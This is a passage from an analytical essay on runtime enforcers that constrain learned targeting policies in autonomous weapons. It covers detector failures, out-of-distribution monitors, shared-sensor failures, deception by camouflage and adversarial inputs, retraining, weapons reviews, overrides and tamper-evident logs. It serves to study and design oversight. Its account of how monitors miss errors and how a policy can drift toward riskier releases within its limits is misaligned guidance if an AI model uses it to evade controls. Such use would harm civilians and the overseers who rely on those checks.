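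In military settings, that assumption often fails. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. None of the detectors had trained on these images. The best approached an average precision of 30%, on a scale where 100% means finding every object without false detections. Small objects filmed from the air were the hardest to detect.

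The task was also easier than distinction, because the detectors only had to find people and vehicles, with tanks and family cars in the same category. Further training on civilian drone footage improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Their result is therefore a reason not to rely on detectors trained on civilian images, but it doesn't measure how well a purpose-built military system can perform.

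### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An enforcer could refuse to act whenever its classifier receives an input unlike its training data. Many detectors of such inputs use the classifier itself. Some treat its low confidence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Others measure how far an image's features, the numbers the network uses internally to represent it, lie from those of the training images.

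Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measurement settles whether an input is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two animals. By the same reasoning, a classifier trained only on tanks and army trucks might confidently take a combine harvester for a tank.

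In tests of 14 image classifiers, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Detectors that use features had trouble too. After a network had learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, one such detector scored 0.537 at distinguishing dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did little better than guessing because the network had not had to learn features that separate dogs from cats.

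Several common remedies brought only partial improvement:

- **Larger models** learned more of the useful features, but slowly. Even the largest one represented some familiar and unfamiliar images too similarly for any feature-based method to separate them.
- **Groups of networks** signal doubt when their members disagree. With more training data, the members agree more, including on inputs they have never met.
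- **An extra category** for "anything else" worked only for objects similar to the examples that the developers had put in it.
- **Training for doubt** on a collection of strange images improved detection in most tests, but made the network over 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar images.

An enforcer can combine the classifier with other checks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combined three monitors around a small network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft was within the planned approach, using its position and attitude, which other sensors would supply in flight. The second rejected images with unusual brightness, saturation, detail or number of edges. The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections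 in training.

By a strict standard, the network was wrong on 20% of the 2,212 test images. Together, the monitors rejected 48% of the images it got wrong, but also 39% of those it got right. In total they rejected about two-fifths of all images, and the network was still wrong on 18% of the rest. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too great for safety-critical use, but they chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so better ones may well exist.

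### Shared sensors and shared mistakes

A learned policy usually selects targets before the enforcer checks them, which should make an approved strike more likely to be lawful. Suppose the policy and the enforcer use separate classifiers, both with the original acceptance rates of 95% for lawful targets and 2% for other objects. The policy proposes 19 lawful targets and about 20 other objects. If the enforcer's errors are independent of the policy's, the enforcer approves an average of 18 of the lawful targets and 0.4 of the others, so about 2% of the approved strikes are unlawful.

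If the policy and the enforcer use the same camera and network, the enforcer accepts the same objects as the policy, and half of the approved strikes are still unlawful. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Even if only one in ten of the policy's mistakes has a cause that also makes the enforcer err, such as a dirty lens or an outdated map, those mistakes always pass, and the share of unlawful strikes rises from 2% to about 11%.

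Dario and colleagues measured something similar when they added noise to their images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of them. The monitor that read the network's internal values caught only 6% of these errors, because the noise disrupted those values. The monitor that examined the raw images rejected every one. With one medium-strength blur, however, the raw-image monitor caught only 16% of the errors, about as many as the one that read internal values.

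Sharing a learned representation can be worse than sharing a camera, because the representation may have discarded information the enforcer needs. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a representation sufficient for a task may omit facts that matter for safety. If recognising a red cross on a roof never affected the patrol aircraft's training score, its network may not have learned to represent red crosses. An enforcer that receives only the network's output then can't detect the emblem, however good its rule is. Wang and colleagues add that the value of a model used to evaluate behaviour depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates.

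### Jamming and deception

An average error rate from testing has little meaning against an opponent, who influences which cases the machine meets.

Jamming cuts off the machine's data by drowning out a signal or blocking a link. An enforcer can handle this fairly simply if it treats missing data as a reason to refuse, as it should when the list of protected sites fails to load. Deception supplies false data that look normal, so the check for missing data never triggers. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs may not help either. Dario and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter an input too subtly for people to notice and still make the network get it wrong.

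In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles but only 56.8 on camouflaged ones, although the vehicles were mostly close to the camera and plainly visible. The detector struggled to identify the type of vehicle.

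The researchers then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs, which raised the score to 69.9 without harming performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. Drawing black bars across the photographs raised it to 62.6, so part of the benefit came from practice with partly hidden objects. But for one specialised type of camouflage, which the generator reproduced poorly, the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9. It rose to 79.8 only after the researchers adapted the generator with 14 real examples and used more artificial images. Developers can therefore prepare a detector for a disguise they have examples of, but an opponent may use a new one.

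This test used only military vehicles, so it measured confusion among possible targets. The results don't show how often a detector would mistake a disguised or damaged civilian vehicle for a military one, which is the more dangerous error under the principle of distinction.

An opponent can also exploit an enforcer that blocks firing whenever its data are doubtful. Making the data doubtful is then enough to stop the machine from firing, which matters most for defensive weapons.

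### What sensors can establish

Some rules depend only on physical quantities, which sensors measure. Others depend on what people are doing and why, and sensor measurements are only evidence of that.

| Fact | What the machine can measure or receive | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's position | Navigation signals, acceleration, height above ground | The size of the error, which a second sensor can help to check |
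| Type of vehicle | Shape, heat, movement | Who is using it, and for what |
| Civilian status | Clothing, objects carried, movement | Whether the person is taking a direct part in hostilities now |
| Surrender | Posture, raised hands, a white flag | Whether the person is giving up the fight |

Better sensors improve the middle column but may not change the last one. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that civilians are protected from attack except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. A person's status can therefore change while their appearance stays the same, as with the ICRC's bus, and a classifier trained on appearance would miss the change.

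R1 and the distance in R2 belong to the first row, so engineers can measure the likely error and add a margin for it. A margin in metres cannot correct a mistake about whether someone has surrendered, so for facts like this the commander can restrict where the machine operates or require a person to decide.

### Remedies and their limits

Independent sensors help most with physical facts. The patrol aircraft's enforcer could check its satellite position against an inertial unit, which tracks movement without outside signals, and block a release if the two differ by more than the margin e. But inertial errors grow with time, so the comparison becomes less useful on a long flight. Radar may help identify a vehicle by detecting what a camera misses, but both sensors may correctly identify a truck without establishing who is inside it.

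Data from outside the machine can supply what its sensors can't measure. A list can mark a building as a hospital even if it looks like an office block. But such data can be out of date. According to The New Indian Express, satellite images had shown changes at the Minab site for almost a decade. An analyst had reportedly noted some of them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of such outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

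An enforcer could give every entry an expiry date and refuse strikes that rely on an expired one. That would force someone to revisit the entry, but they could update it without examining the site.

An enforcer that refuses when uncertain can still make confident mistakes, and the runway experiment shows how many good decisions it may block. Designers can set different limits for different errors, for example by requiring strong evidence that a vehicle is military but accepting weak evidence that a civilian is nearby.

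A human check adds the most when the person has evidence that the machine lacks. Of the 39 objects that passed the first classifier, about 20 were misclassified. An operator who used fresh images to reject nine in ten of those errors would leave 21 objects, about two of them misclassified, but an operator who saw only the classifier's output might reject none. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that in the Minab case, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones.

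People can also go ahead despite a warning. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, from Straight Arrow News, reports that, according to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's systems had flagged some Iranian target records as outdated and senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two of the sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report. An enforcer could block such a strike until someone has re-examined the record, provided that commanders in a hurry lack the authority to switch the enforcer off.

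## Learning, rule changes and human override after approval

Once the patrol aircraft enters service, its developers will want to retrain the policy, its commander will change the rules between missions, and eventually someone will want a release that the enforcer blocks. Each of these can undermine a different part of the evidence used to approve the aircraft.

### When the policy changes

A force can freeze the policy, so every aircraft keeps using the approved version. It can retrain the policy at base, test the new version and release it to the fleet. Or it can let each aircraft keep learning in flight while the enforcer stays fixed.

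Freezing the policy makes it easiest to monitor. Suppose 50 patrol aircraft each fly ten hours a day, and the force wants to show that the policy proposes a forbidden release less than once per 100 hours. By the rule of three, it needs 300 hours without such a proposal, which the fleet flies in less than a day. If each aircraft learns separately, the 50 policies become different and each needs its own 300 hours, which takes 30 days. By then, the record covers versions of the policy that the aircraft no longer uses.

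A policy frozen after approval can't adapt. If the enemy finds a decoy that fools it, the decoy works against every aircraft until the force replaces the policy. Live learning might correct the mistake within hours, but it also lets the enemy influence the training. An enemy that repeatedly stages easy targets beside civilian buildings could train the policy to search there.

| Approach | How fast the machine adapts | Evidence about the version in use |
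|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Not at all | Earlier tests and the whole fleet's record |
| Tested updates | As fast as developers can retrain and test | Tests of that version, but little experience in the field at first |
| Live learning inside a fixed enforcer | Possibly within a mission | The enforcer's limits and a short record from one aircraft |

For most weapons, tested updates are the best compromise because people can examine each version before it is used, though they still need to know which version is running. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes a three-hour flight of Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ testbed in which control passed between three companies' autonomy software. Flight hours from such an aircraft are of little use as evidence unless the log records which software was in control.

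### Which assurances survive an update

An assurance remains valid after an update if it holds for any policy. If testers measured it with one particular policy, they have to measure it again.

| Assurance | After an update |
|---|---|
| The enforcer refuses every release without a valid authorisation (R3) | Survives, because the check doesn't depend on how the policy chose the release |
| The aircraft can always turn back before the boundary (R1) | The proof survives, but the new policy may expose differences between the model and the real aircraft |
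| The fallback works | Survives for the speeds, altitudes and attitudes that testers tried, though the new policy may reach others |
| The enforcer misses at most one forbidden release in 10,000 | Needs new trials with commands from the new policy |
| The policy proposes a forbidden release at most once per 100 hours | Lapses |
| Unnecessary interventions are rare | Lapses, because the new policy may fly closer to the limits |

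A policy can also become more dangerous without proposing anything forbidden. Suppose the old version usually released weapons two kilometres or more from the nearest hospital, and the new one has learned that targets often shelter about 560 metres away. R2 permits releases at that distance because they are outside its 550-metre limit. The number of refusals stays the same, but many more strikes depend on the 50-metre error margin being large enough. The force should therefore record how close permitted releases come to a limit, as well as how often the enforcer refuses a release.

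The enforcer might learn too. Blycha and colleagues propose a component that learns from the responsible person's decisions but can only tighten control, by refusing an act, narrowing the machine's authority or asking for further approval. If the person keeps approving the same kind of act, the component may suggest a rule change, which takes effect only if the person accepts it. A mistake by this component can't permit something the rules forbid, but it can block a necessary shot, so the rules must also limit how far it may tighten control.

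Changes to the enforcer's code need the most scrutiny because all the surviving assurances depend on it. Since September 2026, Pentagon rules have required human review and approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These rules would cover an AI-written change to the enforcer, but they concern code and don't establish how to approve a retrained policy.

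### Weapons reviews and learning in service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to the Protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They must do this during the weapon's "study, development, acquisition or adoption". The United States is not a party but has its own review process, which is older than the Protocol. There is little evidence that most parties carry out such reviews.

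If a machine selects targets, its reviewer must judge whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians. A rifle's reviewer doesn't have to, because the person holding the rifle makes that distinction. For a machine with a learned policy, the reviewer must judge how it will choose targets in situations that nobody has tested. If the policy keeps learning in service, the reviewer must also predict what it will learn.

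Many legal scholars have proposed repeating the review in the field. The law allows for this, because states that conduct reviews generally treat a weapon as new if a modification changes its behaviour in a legally significant way. The ICRC takes a similar view. It should make no difference whether the change was made by a technician or resulted from the machine's own learning.

Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, so a review that covers only what the machine has already learned comes too late. If the patrol aircraft learned on Monday to attack a new kind of vehicle and reviewers examined it on Friday, it would have operated for four days with unreviewed behaviour. Each review must therefore cover the machine's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review.

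How much learning this allows depends on the legal risk. Suppose reviewers examine the aircraft once a month. If learning can only improve how it aims at a moving truck, they can assess the possible results in advance. For example, it might learn to aim slightly ahead of the truck, which wouldn't change the target or the danger to civilians. If learning can also change which vehicles the aircraft treats as military, it might learn to attack ambulances within a month. Monthly reviews would then be inadequate, and the force would have to prevent that kind of learning or review each change before use.

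An enforcer makes forward-looking review easier because it limits how learning can change the aircraft's behaviour. If reviewers have good evidence that R3 works, they can assume that the aircraft will not fire without authorisation, whatever it learns. They cannot assume that its attacks will be proportionate, because R1 to R3 do not limit how the policy weighs civilian harm. To address this, designers could forbid the policy to learn to fire closer to civilians than the original review assumed, even if doing so would destroy more targets. The enforcer would still need to detect the civilians.

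Field reviews are also difficult in practice because reviewers need access to machines in a combat zone, and if each machine learns from its own experience, each needs its own review. Software on the machine could report changes and trigger a review, but that software would need testing too, especially if training could affect it.

According to the Lieber Institute, reviews of autonomous software in the United States depend on whether its behaviour is predictable, explainable and traceable. Runtime assurance can help make the software more predictable by keeping it within limits that testers have validated. But companies often keep their algorithms secret, which restricts what reviewers can examine, and frequent wireless updates make it hard to keep records current.

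### Tying approval to a registered version

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, the November 2026 design by Blycha and colleagues that includes the "legal interlock", would tie a weapons review to the exact version of the machine that reviewers examined. The force would register the machine under a responsible legal person, along with a cryptographic commitment to its identity and the state of its model. The interlock would compare the machine with that registered state.

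A hash, a short code computed from a file, could serve as such a commitment. Changing even one of the policy's numbers produces a different hash. Suppose reviewers approve version 7 of the patrol aircraft's policy, and a technician then loads version 8 by mistake. The hashes don't match, so the aircraft can lose its authority to use weapons before anyone discovers what version 8 does differently.

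Blycha and colleagues list an unauthorised learning update as grounds for revoking the machine's authority to act. The mission's instruments may instead narrow that authority, for example by letting an aircraft patrol but not fire. The architecture would also compare the machine's conduct with the pattern people would expect from its rules, and could narrow its authority before it broke a rule.

Checking that the model matches its registered state proves only whether it has changed since review. The check can't show that the review was thorough or that a new version is worse. The registered state must include everything that influences behaviour. If it left out a stored map or target list, a change to that data could make the machine act differently while its code still matched.

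Live learning is harder to accommodate because every learning step changes the policy's parameters. The architecture would record whether a model's state is fixed, versioned or attested, but Blycha and colleagues leave the details of these categories to a later paper. For now, the design is better suited to tested updates, where each approved version can have its own entry.

The architecture also remains untested. Simulations comparing harm from AI agents with and without it are under way at a supercomputing facility, but Blycha and colleagues have published no results. They have not yet reported how much delay the interlock adds, and they leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons for another paper. They acknowledge that a weapon governed by their architecture would still need an Article 36 review, and that the commander and legal officer would still have to judge distinction and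 proportionality.

### When the rules change

Rule changes are easier to check than changes to a learned policy because people can read the new rule. The enforcer still has to verify that the change came from someone with the authority to make it. For example, the commander's office can digitally sign a new list of protected sites with a secret key, and the enforcer can check the signature with the matching public key. An enemy without the secret key can't forge a list that passes this check.

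An enemy could record an old list with a genuine signature and send it again, so besides checking the signature, the enforcer should reject any list with a lower version number than the one it holds. It should also load a new list completely before using it, so that a broken transmission can't leave it with an incomplete list of hospitals. It should accept no rule changes from the learned policy, because the French ethics committee wanted to rule out weapons that can loosen their own engagement rules.

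Changes that tighten the rules need less protection than changes that loosen them. One authorised officer could immediately add a hospital to the list of protected sites, while removing one could require signatures from both the commander and a legal officer, so that one stolen key would not be enough. Blycha and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for designated classes of attack, in which separate systems controlled by different officers must all approve before the weapon can fire.

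The software's suppliers should not be able to change it on their own authority either. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed national security agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. He also wanted no company to be able to disable such a system. An enforcer that its supplier could lock remotely might conflict with this, so the force should control access to the rules.

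Even a correct rule change can make old test results unreliable. If the commander closes an area that the frozen policy regularly crosses, the policy will keep choosing routes through it, and the enforcer will have to intervene far more often than in testing. SLEEC@run.time lets people upload revised rules while a robot operates, but if the robot is a weapon, testers should first run the current policy under the new rules in a simulator.

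### When the radio link fails

An aircraft out of contact can't receive a new rule. Suppose its last contact is at 06:00, a field hospital opens at 06:10, and the link returns at 07:30. If the list of protected sites remains valid for an hour after the last contact, the enforcer could permit a strike on the hospital between 06:10 and 07:00. After that, it blocks strikes until it receives a current list.

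A shorter validity period reduces the danger to the hospital but makes jamming more effective, because the enemy has to block the link for less time to stop the aircraft from firing. With a ten-minute limit, the list would expire just as the hospital opened, but any jamming longer than ten minutes would disarm the aircraft. Commanders could choose a short limit over a city, where protected sites change often, and a longer one over open sea.

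Blycha and colleagues give the example of a fictional search-and-rescue drone in alpine terrain. Before launch, the drone receives the rules it must apply while out of contact, and dedicated hardware checks each manoeuvre against them. The drone's authority ends at limits set in the mission plan, even if no order to stop reaches it. When the link returns, the drone sends back its records and receives any revocation.

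For the patrol aircraft, the "hardware stop" that follows a revocation should mean blocking the weapons and cutting off the learned policy while a trusted fallback flies the aircraft home. Switching off the flight controls as well would make it crash, possibly onto the people the rules protect.

### Who may override the enforcer

People can override a machine in two directions. They can stop something the enforcer permits or permit something it refuses. Any operator should normally be able to stop an attack, but permission to go ahead requires more authority, because it removes a protection. One possible arrangement for the patrol aircraft is this:

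| Refusal | Who could override it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| R1: the aircraft would leave the mission boundary | The operator, to avoid a collision | A few minutes, and never into another country's airspace |
| R2: the impact point is too close to a protected site | Nobody during a strike; the commander may change the list on legal advice | One site, with an expiry time |
| R3: no valid authorisation exists | Nobody; the operator can issue a new authorisation | One release at one target, within 60 seconds |
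| R4: expected harm exceeds the mission's cap | The commander, after a new assessment | One strike |

Overrides have to be rare and usually right, or they will cause more breaches than the enforcer misses. A policy that proposes one forbidden release per 100 flight hours proposes 10,000 in a million hours. An enforcer that misses one in 10,000 lets one through and refuses the other 9,999. If people wrongly override one refusal in 1,000, they add about ten breaches, bringing the total to about 11 against a target of one per million hours. Testers therefore need to include the people who can override the enforcer in their trials, under realistic time pressure.

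Blycha and colleagues note that a high volume of requests can wear these reviewers down until they approve by reflex. They propose that the mission's rules limit how many requests may reach a person. Too many requests would then narrow the machine's authority or require a second approver. The machine could not create, suppress or bypass a request, and approval would permit only the exact act the person was shown. For example, the patrol aircraft could not use approval for a strike on one truck to attack another.

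None of this ensures that the person decides well, and Blycha and colleagues place the quality of that decision outside their architecture. The Lieber Institute similarly warns that supervision doesn't guarantee meaningful judgement in fast or long operations, particularly when one operator supervises several machines. Naming an officer for each override at least makes that officer answerable for it. Blycha and colleagues explain that Australia's defence policy already requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function and bars that officer from transferring accountability to a technology.

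### What the log must contain

After a strike on a hospital, investigators need to establish whether the policy proposed it, whether the enforcer missed it, or whether a person overrode a refusal. The log should therefore add several items to the command, sensor data and decision that it already records:

- the version of the policy, the enforcer and the rules
- the version and age of the list of protected sites
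- the state of the radio link and the time of the last contact
- the name, authority and stated reason of anyone who overrode a refusal

The times matter as much as the entries, because an order to cancel an attack may reach the aircraft after it has released its weapon. Blycha and colleagues would record both when authority ends and when the machine stops, so that investigators can measure the interval.

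Each log entry can include a hash of the previous one. Altering an old entry then breaks the chain, and anyone with an earlier signed copy can detect the change. But the chain can't show that an entry was true when the enforcer wrote it. Blycha and colleagues list forged or suppressed records among the threats their design has yet to address. The log is also lost if the aircraft crashes while out of contact, so the aircraft should send copies whenever it can.

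### Policy at the end of 2026

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its latest published version, from January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike.

In a White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president ordered the secretary of war to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. In November, Blycha and colleagues still found no public evidence of the update. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An enforcer with a good log would support both monitoring and correction, but the memorandum doesn't specify how much of the corrective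 action a person must take.

US targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision that it has not released publicly. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. People currently initiate actions, but a new chapter on the future of targeting envisages AI initiating them while people monitor it. The chapter says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

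A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the new chapter, because the official described current practice and the chapter is about future practice. If the force adopted the chapter's monitoring model, R3 would have to change so that the aircraft could fire when the operator is silent, whereas it now holds fire. An enemy who jammed the link would then remove the operator's chance to object without stopping the attack.

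The Pentagon has also shortened the approval process for weapons used against drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov. Lawyers should complete weapons reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and officials will issue interim approvals if testing indicates low or manageable risk.

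The rule against repeated safety reviews is reasonable for a weapon that stays the same, but for a learned policy, it depends on who decides whether retraining is a "material change" and whether it creates new risk. A small update may alter thousands of parameters with no visible effect in most situations, and the force may discover the new risk only by running the tests that the memo is meant to avoid. A sensible reading would treat every change to a policy that selects targets as material until a standard set of tests shows otherwise.

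Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a new version of the guidance, dated 5 November, changed which legal office handles completed reviews. Hegseth also told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Delay can get people killed when a drone is approaching a base. But if officials have to justify only their refusals, they have a reason to approve doubtful requests. The force should therefore record the risks of approval just as carefully.

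No treaty yet deals specifically with military machines that keep learning in service. The states that met in Geneva in November 2026 have until 2028 to develop their instrument on autonomous weapons. Their draft limit on weapons that change their own mission parameters is not binding.

### Do enforced limits make a learning weapon predictable enough?

The ICRC objects to autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand or predict, and it regards learning after activation as a particular danger. An enforcer limits the consequences of a learned policy's unpredictability but doesn't make the policy predictable. Whether this answers the objection depends on what remains possible within those limits.

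A ship's defensive gun might be allowed to fire only at fast objects flying towards the ship, in a sector without civilian traffic. The learned policy may choose its shots in surprising ways, but the commander can judge in advance that any shot it can take would be lawful. In this case, enforced limits largely meet the objection, as long as the sector stays empty of civilians and the sensors measure speed and direction correctly.

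The same approach fails over a town. An enforcer that upholds R1 and R2 perfectly still permits an attack on a family car 600 metres from the nearest hospital. R3 helps only if the operator can tell that a family is in the car. The commander can't approve in advance every outcome the rules still permit, because some would be unlawful. Tight enough limits on place, time and type of target could exclude the unlawful outcomes, but they might also leave the weapon with few uses.

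The US position gives enforcers a larger role. The directive calls for appropriate human judgement, and a commander can exercise some of it by choosing the limits before the mission. The Lieber Institute describes runtime assurance as a concrete way to meet legal expectations of predictability and control. The ICRC also wants strict limits, but it insists that people determine whether each attack is lawful. Both the US and the ICRC would therefore favour a reliable enforcer, but they differ over whether a commander who sets good limits has done enough.

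The lawyer Shin-Shin Hua has argued that human control of learning weapons may become unnecessary or even harm compliance with IHL. Suppose a guided weapon detects a bus entering the target area six seconds before impact and can still divert to empty ground. If the rules require an operator to confirm the diversion, and confirmation takes eight seconds, the weapon hits the bus. Human control also does harm if a tired officer overrides a weapon that has correctly blocked an attack.

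These examples count against requiring a machine to get a person's consent before it holds back, and against making its refusals easy to override. They don't count against letting a person stop an attack, or against having a person judge a target when that person has better information than the machine. The weapon could divert without anyone's approval, but the operator would still decide whether to launch it.
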